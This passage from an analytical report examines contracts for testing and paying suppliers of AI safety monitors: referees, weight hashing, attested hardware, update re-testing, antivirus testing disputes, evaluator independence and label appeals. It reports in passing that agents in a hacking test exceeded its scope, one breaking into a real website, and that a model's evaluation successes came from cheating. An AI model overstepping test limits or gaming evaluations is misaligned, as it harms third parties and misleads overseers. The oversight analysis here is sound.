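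A supplier that used the cheaper monitor for a tenth of requests would reach eight disagreements 4% of the time. With 2,000 transcripts and a limit of 30 disagreements, the referee would detect this about nine times in ten but would wrongly suspect an honest supplier in about one check in 50. The smaller check is probably enough, because this supplier would save only $1,000 a month and lower the catch rate by half a percentage point.

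### Fingerprints and surprise copies

When the buyer runs the monitor itself, it can compare files instead of verdicts. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file changes the code. The check works like this:

1. The referee calculates a hash for everything that affects the monitor's verdicts, including its weights (the trained parameters), instructions, fixed rules, threshold and software.
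2. The referee tests exactly those files.
3. The buyer's servers recalculate the hashes whenever the monitor starts and record them.
4. The buyer pays the tested rate only for the days on which the hashes match.

The settings are as important as the weights. Qihoo's tested product and its public one had different engines turned on, so hashes of the engines alone might have matched.

Hashing the weights takes little time and reveals nothing useful about them. But if the supplier hosts the monitor and calculates the hashes itself, they are no better evidence than the supplier's own assurance that it is running the tested monitor.

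The referee can instead arrive on an unannounced day and copy the monitor from the servers handling real traffic. This takes little of the supplier's time, but a supplier that hosts its own monitor would have to give the referee its most valuable asset. Anyone who stole the copy could also use it to search for attacks that the monitor misses. Many suppliers would probably agree only if the referee worked on computers that the supplier had locked down, or if the supplier and referee each held part of the key needed to decrypt the copy.

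A supplier can't provide hashes or surprise copies of the parts of a monitor that it rents. Apollo, for example, can't hand over the weights of the outside models in Watcher. Such a supplier can only record the model version it requested, so the buyer has to trust both the supplier and the model's developer.

### Cutting the outside connection

The referee can run the monitor on computers with no outside connection so that telemetry does not disclose the test. If the buyer places seeded cases among its real traffic, the live monitor must also have no outside connection, because it will process those cases.

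The supplier gives up little secrecy under this arrangement, but it improves the monitor more slowly because it no longer sees new attacks as they arrive. The buyer could send it retired attacks and wrongly flagged transcripts each month. The supplier might still learn about a new attack several weeks late, so the buyer should send urgent examples sooner and stop using them to calculate pay.

Some monitors work poorly or not at all without a connection. An antivirus product that checks files against an online database would do worse in a sealed lab than on a user's computer, and Watcher would not work without its rented models. For such monitors, the referee can allow connections only to the outside services they need, and forbid those services to share the transcripts with the supplier.

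### Attested hardware

Some chips can prove which software they are running. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights as they load and signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the tested monitor. The chip also keeps the weights hidden from the owner of the computer, so a supplier can prove that it is using the right monitor without showing the monitor to the buyer.

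Zhou and colleagues report that this protection adds less than 7% to the running time of most language-model requests on Nvidia's Hopper chips. If computing makes up the whole $20,000 monthly cost of the better monitor, a 7% increase would be $1,400 a month. In an earlier example, random inspections cost $4,000 a month without a deposit from the supplier and $800 with one. Cai and colleagues found that the protection delayed a small model's first word by 6 to 11 milliseconds, which few users of a coding agent would notice.

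This works only with the provider's cooperation, so customers of ordinary AI services can't impose it. A large AI developer that buys from a small monitoring firm can require that cooperation in the contract. The supplier may still have to give up some secrecy, since Cai and colleagues note that the software around the model should be open for inspection. Otherwise, the buyer knows that a particular program is running but not what it does. The buyer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have found ways around earlier versions of this technology.

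A mathematical proof that the right model produced an answer would remove the need to rely on the chip. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about half an hour of computing to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow for a million transcripts a month.

A supplied model may also contain hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances and that testing misses. Comparing hashes would not detect it, because a match shows only that the tested and live copies are identical.

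### Testing again after each update

A strict rule would let the supplier release a new version only after the referee had tested it. The buyer would always know what it was running, but a fix for a new attack might take weeks to arrive. The supplier would also have a reason to save up small improvements instead of releasing them.

It is better to let updates go live immediately, record the hash and the time, and test each version soon afterwards. The buyer can then pay for each version according to how long it ran. If a version that catches 320 of the 400 harmful cases runs for 20 days and one that catches 300 runs for the next 10, the month's pay is

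$250 × (20 × 320 + 10 × 300) / 30 = about $78,300.

A full test costs about $2,000 in computing, so running one for every weekly update would cost roughly $8,000 a month. For a small update, the referee could use all 400 harmful cases but only 10,000 of the harmless ones, which would cost about $200. This smaller test is enough to reveal a large rise in false alarms, and the referee can run the full test at the end of the month on the version then in use.

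The referee should report only the combined monthly payment, so that the supplier doesn't get extra scores to learn from. The supplier then won't know which update helped, but it can use its practice set if it wants quicker feedback.

The record of hashes also establishes who is responsible for a change. If the buyer raises the threshold on 12 June and the catch rate falls, the buyer should pay the supplier based on the settings that the referee tested. If the supplier changed the threshold, the supplier should bear the loss. Sometimes an outside company retires a model that the monitor depends on. The supplier chose to rely on that company, so the contract should treat the replacement as an ordinary update and pay the supplier according to how well the new version works.

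## Who runs the test and who pays the tester

The referee's pay must not depend on the test result, even though the supplier's has to. A referee paid 1% of the supplier's income would make $2.50 by recording a miss as a catch. If it were paid 1% of the buyer's savings instead, it would make the same amount by recording a catch as a miss.

A flat fee removes that temptation, but the referee may still expect to lose its next contract if its client dislikes the result. Suppose a referee charges $15,000 a month (an invented price) and expects to keep the work for another two years, worth $360,000 in total. If an unwelcome score makes it ten percentage points more likely to lose that work, reporting the score costs it $36,000 in expected revenue. The contract can still penalise the referee for mistakes, as Vigilant Incentives does with auditors, provided it penalises scores that are too high as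 heavily as scores that are too low.

### Buyer, competitor, laboratory or public body

The buyer is the most convenient party to run the test because it already has the traffic and the reviewers, and it doesn't have to show private transcripts to anyone else. But at $250 per catch, it saves $10,000 a month if it picks attacks hard enough to push the catch rate from 80% to 70%. A buyer may also want the score to be too high if it publishes the catch rate as evidence that its agents are safe, since paying an extra $10,000 for an inflated 90% could look like cheap publicity. The supplier can't easily tell which of these motives is stronger.

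A competing supplier knows better than most how monitors fail, but it may win the contract if its rival scores badly. Shared liability might change its motives. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make AI developers bear part of the cost of one another's catastrophes, which would give each a stake in the others' safety. Monitor suppliers that guaranteed each other's work would have a similar reason to test it thoroughly. But they would all lose money when the buyer learned of a failure, which would give them a reason not to report what they found.

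A hired laboratory usually has no monitor to sell, but it needs customers. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute needs no fee from either company, but it sets its own priorities and is unlikely to run tests every month to settle a private invoice.

Being a public body doesn't guarantee careful testing either. OpenAI (2026) describes two failures that came to light within a week of each other that summer. The UK AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access during a hacking test without telling them clearly how they could use it. It identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Irregular, a laboratory that works with OpenAI, meant to run its test without internet access but set it up wrongly. A model then broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. A referee that stores new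 attacks and sealed copies of monitors needs good security, whoever employs it.

| Referee | Main advantage | Main risk | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Already has the traffic | Saves $250 for every catch it doesn't count | An outside laboratory marks a random sample again |
| Competing supplier | Knows how monitors fail | Gains customers when a rival scores badly | It may propose attacks but not label or score them |
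| Hired laboratory | Usually sells no monitor | Wants to please whoever can replace it | Both companies appoint it for a fixed term |
| Public body | Needs no fee from either company | Has other priorities | It inspects the referee instead of running each test |

For a monthly payment, the best choice is probably a laboratory that the buyer and supplier appoint together for two years. Each would pay half the fee in advance, and neither could dismiss the laboratory alone. The laboratory would still want both companies to renew its contract, so it would again be under pressure to please them towards the end of the term, but the two companies would want opposite errors.

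### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

Antivirus companies and testers have fought in court over who may run a test. In April 2016 the security company CrowdStrike hired the testing firm NSS Labs to test its Falcon product privately. CrowdStrike considered the tests faulty and ended the arrangement. Its concerns included legitimate programs such as Skype showing up as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). NSS still ran a public test, using a copy of Falcon it had obtained through a reseller.

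CrowdStrike's terms barred customers from sharing the product with outsiders and from "any competitive analysis". On 10 February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to stop NSS from presenting its results at a large security conference four days later.

In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, a judge of the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block publication of the report. The judge found no sign that NSS had used confidential information from the private test, and no trade secrets in the report. The judge also thought that a testing firm could hardly survive if any company that disliked its methods could block publication. If the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could rebut them publicly, and customers would learn something from the argument.

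NSS published the report and sold it for $2,500, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. Falcon came 12th of 13 and received a "caution" rating. The judge had hoped for a public debate, but it was limited, partly because the lawsuit continued. NSS's chief executive told CyberScoop that the suit was "keeping us from debating the facts publicly".

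In May 2019 the two companies reached a confidential settlement, and NSS retracted the Falcon results and apologised. It said the testing had been incomplete and Falcon had not been properly configured with its prevention features on. Because the statement was part of a settlement, it may reflect bargaining as well as the evidence. Still, a product tested with its main protection off will do badly. The correction came 27 months after the report, by which time a monitor supplier with a monthly contract would have lost 27 payments or gone out of business.

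NSS's sources of income also matter in this case. NSS sold private tests to security companies and public reports to readers. CrowdStrike called it a "pay-to-play testing organization", while NSS Labs (2019) said that companies paid nothing to take part in its group tests. Both may be partly true, since a firm that charges nothing for a public test can still hope to sell private tests to the companies it rates. A monitoring contract should therefore bar the tester from selling other services to the buyer or the supplier while the contract is in force.

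### Cylance and the choice of samples

Cylance, which sold antivirus software based on machine learning, had a longer quarrel with the testers. AV-Comparatives, one of the laboratories that exposed Qihoo, and MRG Effitas, a British laboratory, tried to buy Cylance's product through dealers in Italy and Austria. Neither dealer could get a licence, so the laboratories used a third party's. They paid for the test themselves, according to their *Real-World Protection Test* (2016).

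Cylance's product blocked 92% of 110 malware samples and a Kaspersky product blocked 98%, a gap only just larger than chance would explain. A second test used 40 exploits, which are attacks that take advantage of flaws in other software. Cylance's product protected the computer in 29 cases and Kaspersky's in 39, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

The published exploit scores were 63% and 94%, although the products had stopped 72.5% and 97.5% of the attacks. The laboratories gave five points for stopping an attack before any of its code ran, and four for stopping it later but before the final malware started. Cylance earned five points in 10 cases and four in 19, for 126 of 200 possible points, or 63%. The rule is defensible, since even a little hostile code can do damage, but it widened the gap between the products from 25 percentage points to 31. A tester free to choose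 the scoring rule could change a supplier's pay without changing any test cases, so the contract has to fix the rule before the test.

Cylance argued that most outside tests favoured older companies, whose products relied on lists of known malware. In iTnews' *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating*, its founder said that the company never gamed tests and that customers should test products on their own systems. But customers need malware for such a test, and Cylance supplied some of it.

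SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* describes a case in which Cylance gave a potential customer 48 samples. Cylance's product flagged all 48, and its competitors' products flagged fewer. An engineer became suspicious of nine of the files, and further tests showed that seven of them were harmless. A perfect product would have ignored those seven and scored 41 out of 48, or 85%, while Cylance's scored 100% because it flagged them.

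Cylance flagged all seven harmless files in the set, which nobody would have noticed if the engineer had not looked at the samples. SecurityWeek put the false alarm rate at just over 14.5%, or seven files in 48, but seven out of seven is the more relevant figure.

Cylance said it altered known malware so that no product would recognise it, and that this sometimes broke the file. It denied supplying harmless files on purpose. That is plausible, and NSS's chief executive defended the approach while calling its execution "problematic". The customer's comparison was wrong whether or not Cylance meant to supply harmless files. A buyer that runs its own test on cases from the supplier has left much of the testing to the supplier.

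Rivals can influence tests too. In June 2016, four months after the test with AV-Comparatives, MRG Effitas ran another comparison of Cylance's product, this time at the request of Cylance's competitor Sophos, according to Sophos's *Thoughts on comparative testing* (2016). The laboratory may have used equally fair methods both times, but readers need to know who asked for a test. Cylance also publicised a good result, issuing a press release when NSS ranked it third in the 2017 test that put Falcon 12th.

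### The AMTSO standard and its critics

In May 2018 the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include antivirus companies and testers, adopted rules for how the two sides should deal with each other. The standard mainly requires laboratories to disclose their test plans to the companies before testing begins, and it doesn't tell them how to test. According to the foreword, opaque or unfair tests cost companies money and distract them from detecting threats, and communication makes a fair test more likely. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) is a later version, intended for anyone who tests or rates such products.

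NSS refused to follow the standard, and in September 2018 it sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and another antivirus company, ESET, under competition law. It claimed that companies had agreed to boycott testers that didn't comply, and had used their licences to prevent comparative tests. It also argued that advance notice of a test let companies prepare for the particular threats in it.

Another objection concerned who had written the rules. AMTSO admitted in court that antivirus companies outnumbered testers among its members. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice pointed out that a large majority vote doesn't show consensus if one interest group holds most of the votes. The department asked the court not to assume, without evidence, that AMTSO qualified for the legal protection Congress gives to balanced standards bodies, but it did not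 say that the standard was unlawful.

In August 2019 the judge dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS to amend it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* notes that the standard was voluntary, that its stated purpose was plausible, and that NSS had alleged no facts showing that ESET or AMTSO had joined a conspiracy. ESET had voted against the standard. The judge decided only whether the complaint was adequate, so the ruling does not settle whether advance notice helps companies cheat.

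NSS filed a new complaint and dropped it in December 2019, saying that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced" and that companies were working better with testers. Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec, credited its own motion to dismiss the new complaint and noted that NSS withdrew the day before its response was due. CrowdStrike had already left the case under the settlement in May. The standard is still in use. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026), a test plan dated that January, follows version 1.3.

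NSS was right that a company shouldn't see the test cases in advance, but a laboratory can still disclose the number of cases, the scoring rule, the false alarm limit, and each product's settings. If NSS and CrowdStrike had agreed on Falcon's settings before the 2017 test, they would probably have noticed that its prevention features were off. NSS and MRG Effitas told Ars Technica, in an article reposted by Low (2017), that they collected live malware themselves and shared it with companies only after the test. An AI developer's referee could likewise agree on the method with the supplier before the test and show the supplier the cases once they are out of use.

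The contract should also give the referee an explicit right to test. AV-Comparatives says it will publish results regardless of a product's licence terms, relying on Austrian consumer law. The Delaware judge cited a US law that voids some restrictions on reviewing products. A negotiated contract between two companies may not get the same protection as a consumer's licence.

### How AI developers pay outside evaluators

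AI evaluators mostly test developers' own models, so the company that pays is usually the one whose model is being tested. OpenAI published its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as money or as free or subsidised use of its models, though some decline. No payment depends on the result of an assessment.

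The terms give OpenAI considerable control over what assessors publish. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. It says this is to protect confidential information and check facts, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. But the contract excerpts it published require written approval and don't limit the grounds for refusing it. They also treat the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement as OpenAI's confidential information.

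These terms may suit research on an unreleased model, but they would not suit a referee in a payment contract. A buyer that could withhold a report could delay a payment or hide an underpayment. The referee should send the score to both companies at the same time, without needing either company's approval. The buyer could still keep the transcripts secret.

METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A developer therefore can't punish it by cutting a fee, but can still deny it access or restrict what it publishes. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October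 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it believed that publishing this evidence could speed up other developers.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the report had understated the acceleration. So METR could publicly criticise the company that had given it access, even though outsiders couldn't check much of its evidence. If the referee reported only a score, a monitor supplier couldn't check the evidence either. An auditor that both companies trust should be able to see all of it, including the cases still in use.

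Apollo Research, which has announced a pilot to conduct independent evaluation inside OpenAI, has a different potential conflict because it also sells a monitor, Watcher. Apollo could be assessing safeguards that include its own product if OpenAI bought Watcher, or a rival's product if OpenAI bought a competing monitor. Nothing public suggests that either has happened. An evaluator with a product to sell can still do useful work, but it shouldn't run a test that determines payment for its own product or a competitor's.

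According to OpenAI's later guide, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), an evaluation report should state the claim the test is meant to support, the exact system tested, how much computing and how many attempts the evaluators allowed, and how they looked for effects that could distort the score. In the guide's example, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the model first appeared able to complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours when METR discounted successes that came from cheating.

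According to the guide, the attack used to test a safeguard should match the attacker the safeguard is supposed to stop. For example, the UK AI Security Institute built a program that applied one method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards to every harmful request in a set OpenAI supplied. A referee's report on a monitor should also state who chose the evaluator, who paid and who approved the report, which the guide's list of disclosures doesn't include.

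A monthly test can't rely on unpaid work in the long term. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessment can't reach the depth and scale it needs without clear economic models, and it lists sustainable funding among the unsolved problems.

### When the funder has the answers

Epoch AI, a research organisation, published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to their solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch had not told all the mathematicians who wrote the problems where the money came from, and acknowledged it should have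 been more open.

Epoch's remedy was a holdout, a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the other problems than on the holdout, that would suggest it had learned the answers. But with only 50 held-out problems and a score of about 25%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points.

The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have let its version use more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

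Withholding only the labels would do little to protect a test of a safety monitor, because anyone who reads a transcript in which a user asks how to make a nerve agent can guess that the right label is "harmful". Withholding only the answers works reasonably well in mathematics, where a clear question can have an answer that is extremely hard to find. For a safety monitor, the referee therefore has to keep the transcripts secret as well as the labels, and the supplier must not own any of the cases that determine its pay, even if it helped to fund the test.

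### Developers that choose their own certifiers

Lawmakers are considering a larger role for private evaluators. In the leading proposals, a government sets safety goals and licenses independent verification organisations to check whether AI developers meet them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these organisations, which might then compete for business by being lenient.

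Connecticut has gone furthest, with an AI law enacted in spring 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to use licensed verifiers. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in a House committee.

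The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that the bill separates two jobs. A licensed verifier judges whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, and an outside auditor certifies that the developer follows the plan. The government would also license and oversee the verifiers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Supporters can reasonably reply to LawAI that a verifier has a reason to be strict because it could lose its licence.

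That reply depends on how often the government would notice leniency. A developer with five verifiers to choose from needs only one to be lenient. If each had a 20% chance of being lenient, the chance that at least one was would be about two in three. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the verifier model, explains independence by saying that assurance "is not the vendor checking its own work". A verifier that the developer chooses and pays could fit that description and still want to please the developer.

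LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would want an accurate assessment because it would have to pay for the resulting harm if it judged a developer too leniently. Another LawAI article compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets no credit for it, while a company that insures the whole street benefits from every improvement.

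In the running example, where each missed transcript costs $5,000, an insurer that covered every miss would expect to pay $100,000 a month with the better monitor and $125,000 with the cheaper one. It would gladly pay a referee to find out which was running. But if only 5% of misses were discovered, its expected payments would be $5,000 and $6,250, and the $1,250 difference would not cover the $2,000 in computing that a full test costs. The true difference may be larger, because the most damaging misses are probably also the easiest to discover.

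Insurers would also have to agree to sell the policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers lack the data on past losses needed to set prices, and warns that policies excluding AI are becoming entrenched. It recommends a federal database of incidents, government support for losses too large for private insurers, and licensing for independent verifiers. It therefore treats verification and insurance as complementary, whereas LawAI presents one as the replacement for the other.

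The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. LawAI's objection applies here too, because each company will hire its own auditor.

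Those auditors would assess the developer that hires them, whereas a monitoring referee assesses the developer's supplier. A low score would save the developer money, which offers some protection against a lenient referee. That protection disappears if the developer also gives the score to its auditor as evidence of safety. In that case the auditor should check the referee's work directly, including a sample of the labels.

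### What employees may tell the referee

A referee depends on the buyer's staff to explain what its systems do and to report problems that no test covers. This arrangement can fail badly when people disagree about what staff may say, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

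The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that all three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

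A monitoring contract can make such disputes less likely by naming the employees who may speak to the referee, listing the records they may share, and providing a secure channel for sharing them. It should also let any employee report a suspected problem with the test to the referee without a manager's permission. The buyer will want to keep employees from using the channel to send out unrelated secrets, so the contract should restrict it to information about the monitor and its test.

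### Appeals against a label

A referee needs a way to correct its mistakes faster than NSS did. Most disputes will concern labels, and many complaints will be weak. AV-Comparatives (2026) reports that antivirus companies contest its labels on grounds such as a program's language, other companies' detections, or problems years ago with unrelated software from the same distributor. It often rejects these arguments because applying them consistently would mean labelling almost every clean program as malware at some point. A monitoring contract should likewise exclude other monitors' verdicts as evidence in disputes.

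The supplier can't contest a label on a case it hasn't seen, and showing it a case that is still in use would give away an answer. The simplest solution is to hold appeals after the referee retires the cases:

1. The referee sends the supplier and the buyer the retired transcripts, their labels and the monitor's verdicts.
2. Either company has 30 days to contest a label, and must explain how it conflicts with the written definitions in the contract.
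3. Three experts read each contested transcript separately. They don't know the original label, the monitor's verdict or who appealed.
4. The majority decides. If the experts agree that the definitions don't settle the case, the referee removes it from the score.
5. The referee recalculates the payment and records the experts' reasons.

If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in about 3% of cases. The true figure will be higher because experts tend to misjudge the same ambiguous transcripts.

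Appeals need a small fee, which the referee returns if the appeal succeeds. In the running example, removing one missed case from the 400 raises the catch rate from 320/400 to 320/399, which is worth about $200 to the supplier if the buyer pays in proportion to the rate. With a $50 fee, an appeal is worthwhile only if it has at least a one in five chance of success. If every label was right and the supplier contested all 80 of its misses, it would gain about $450 from the experts' mistakes and lose about $3,900 in fees. If a case has counted towards four monthly payments, the gain from removing it is four times as large, and the fee should be too.

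The buyer has much less reason to appeal than the supplier. If the buyer shows that one of the 320 catches was a harmless transcript, the rate falls from 320/400 to 319/399, which saves the buyer only about $50. Suppliers will therefore bring most of the appeals, and corrections will tend to raise their pay even if the original errors were evenly balanced. To offset this, the referee should send the experts every case on which its own labellers disagreed, whether or not anyone appeals, and should charge the buyer a quarter of what it charges the supplier for an appeal.

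The experts' reasons can improve the definitions, but a new definition should apply only to later tests, because the supplier built its monitor under the old one. While an appeal is pending, the buyer should pay the undisputed amount and put the rest in a third party's account. With 30 appeals on cases used for one month, the disputed amount would be about $6,000.
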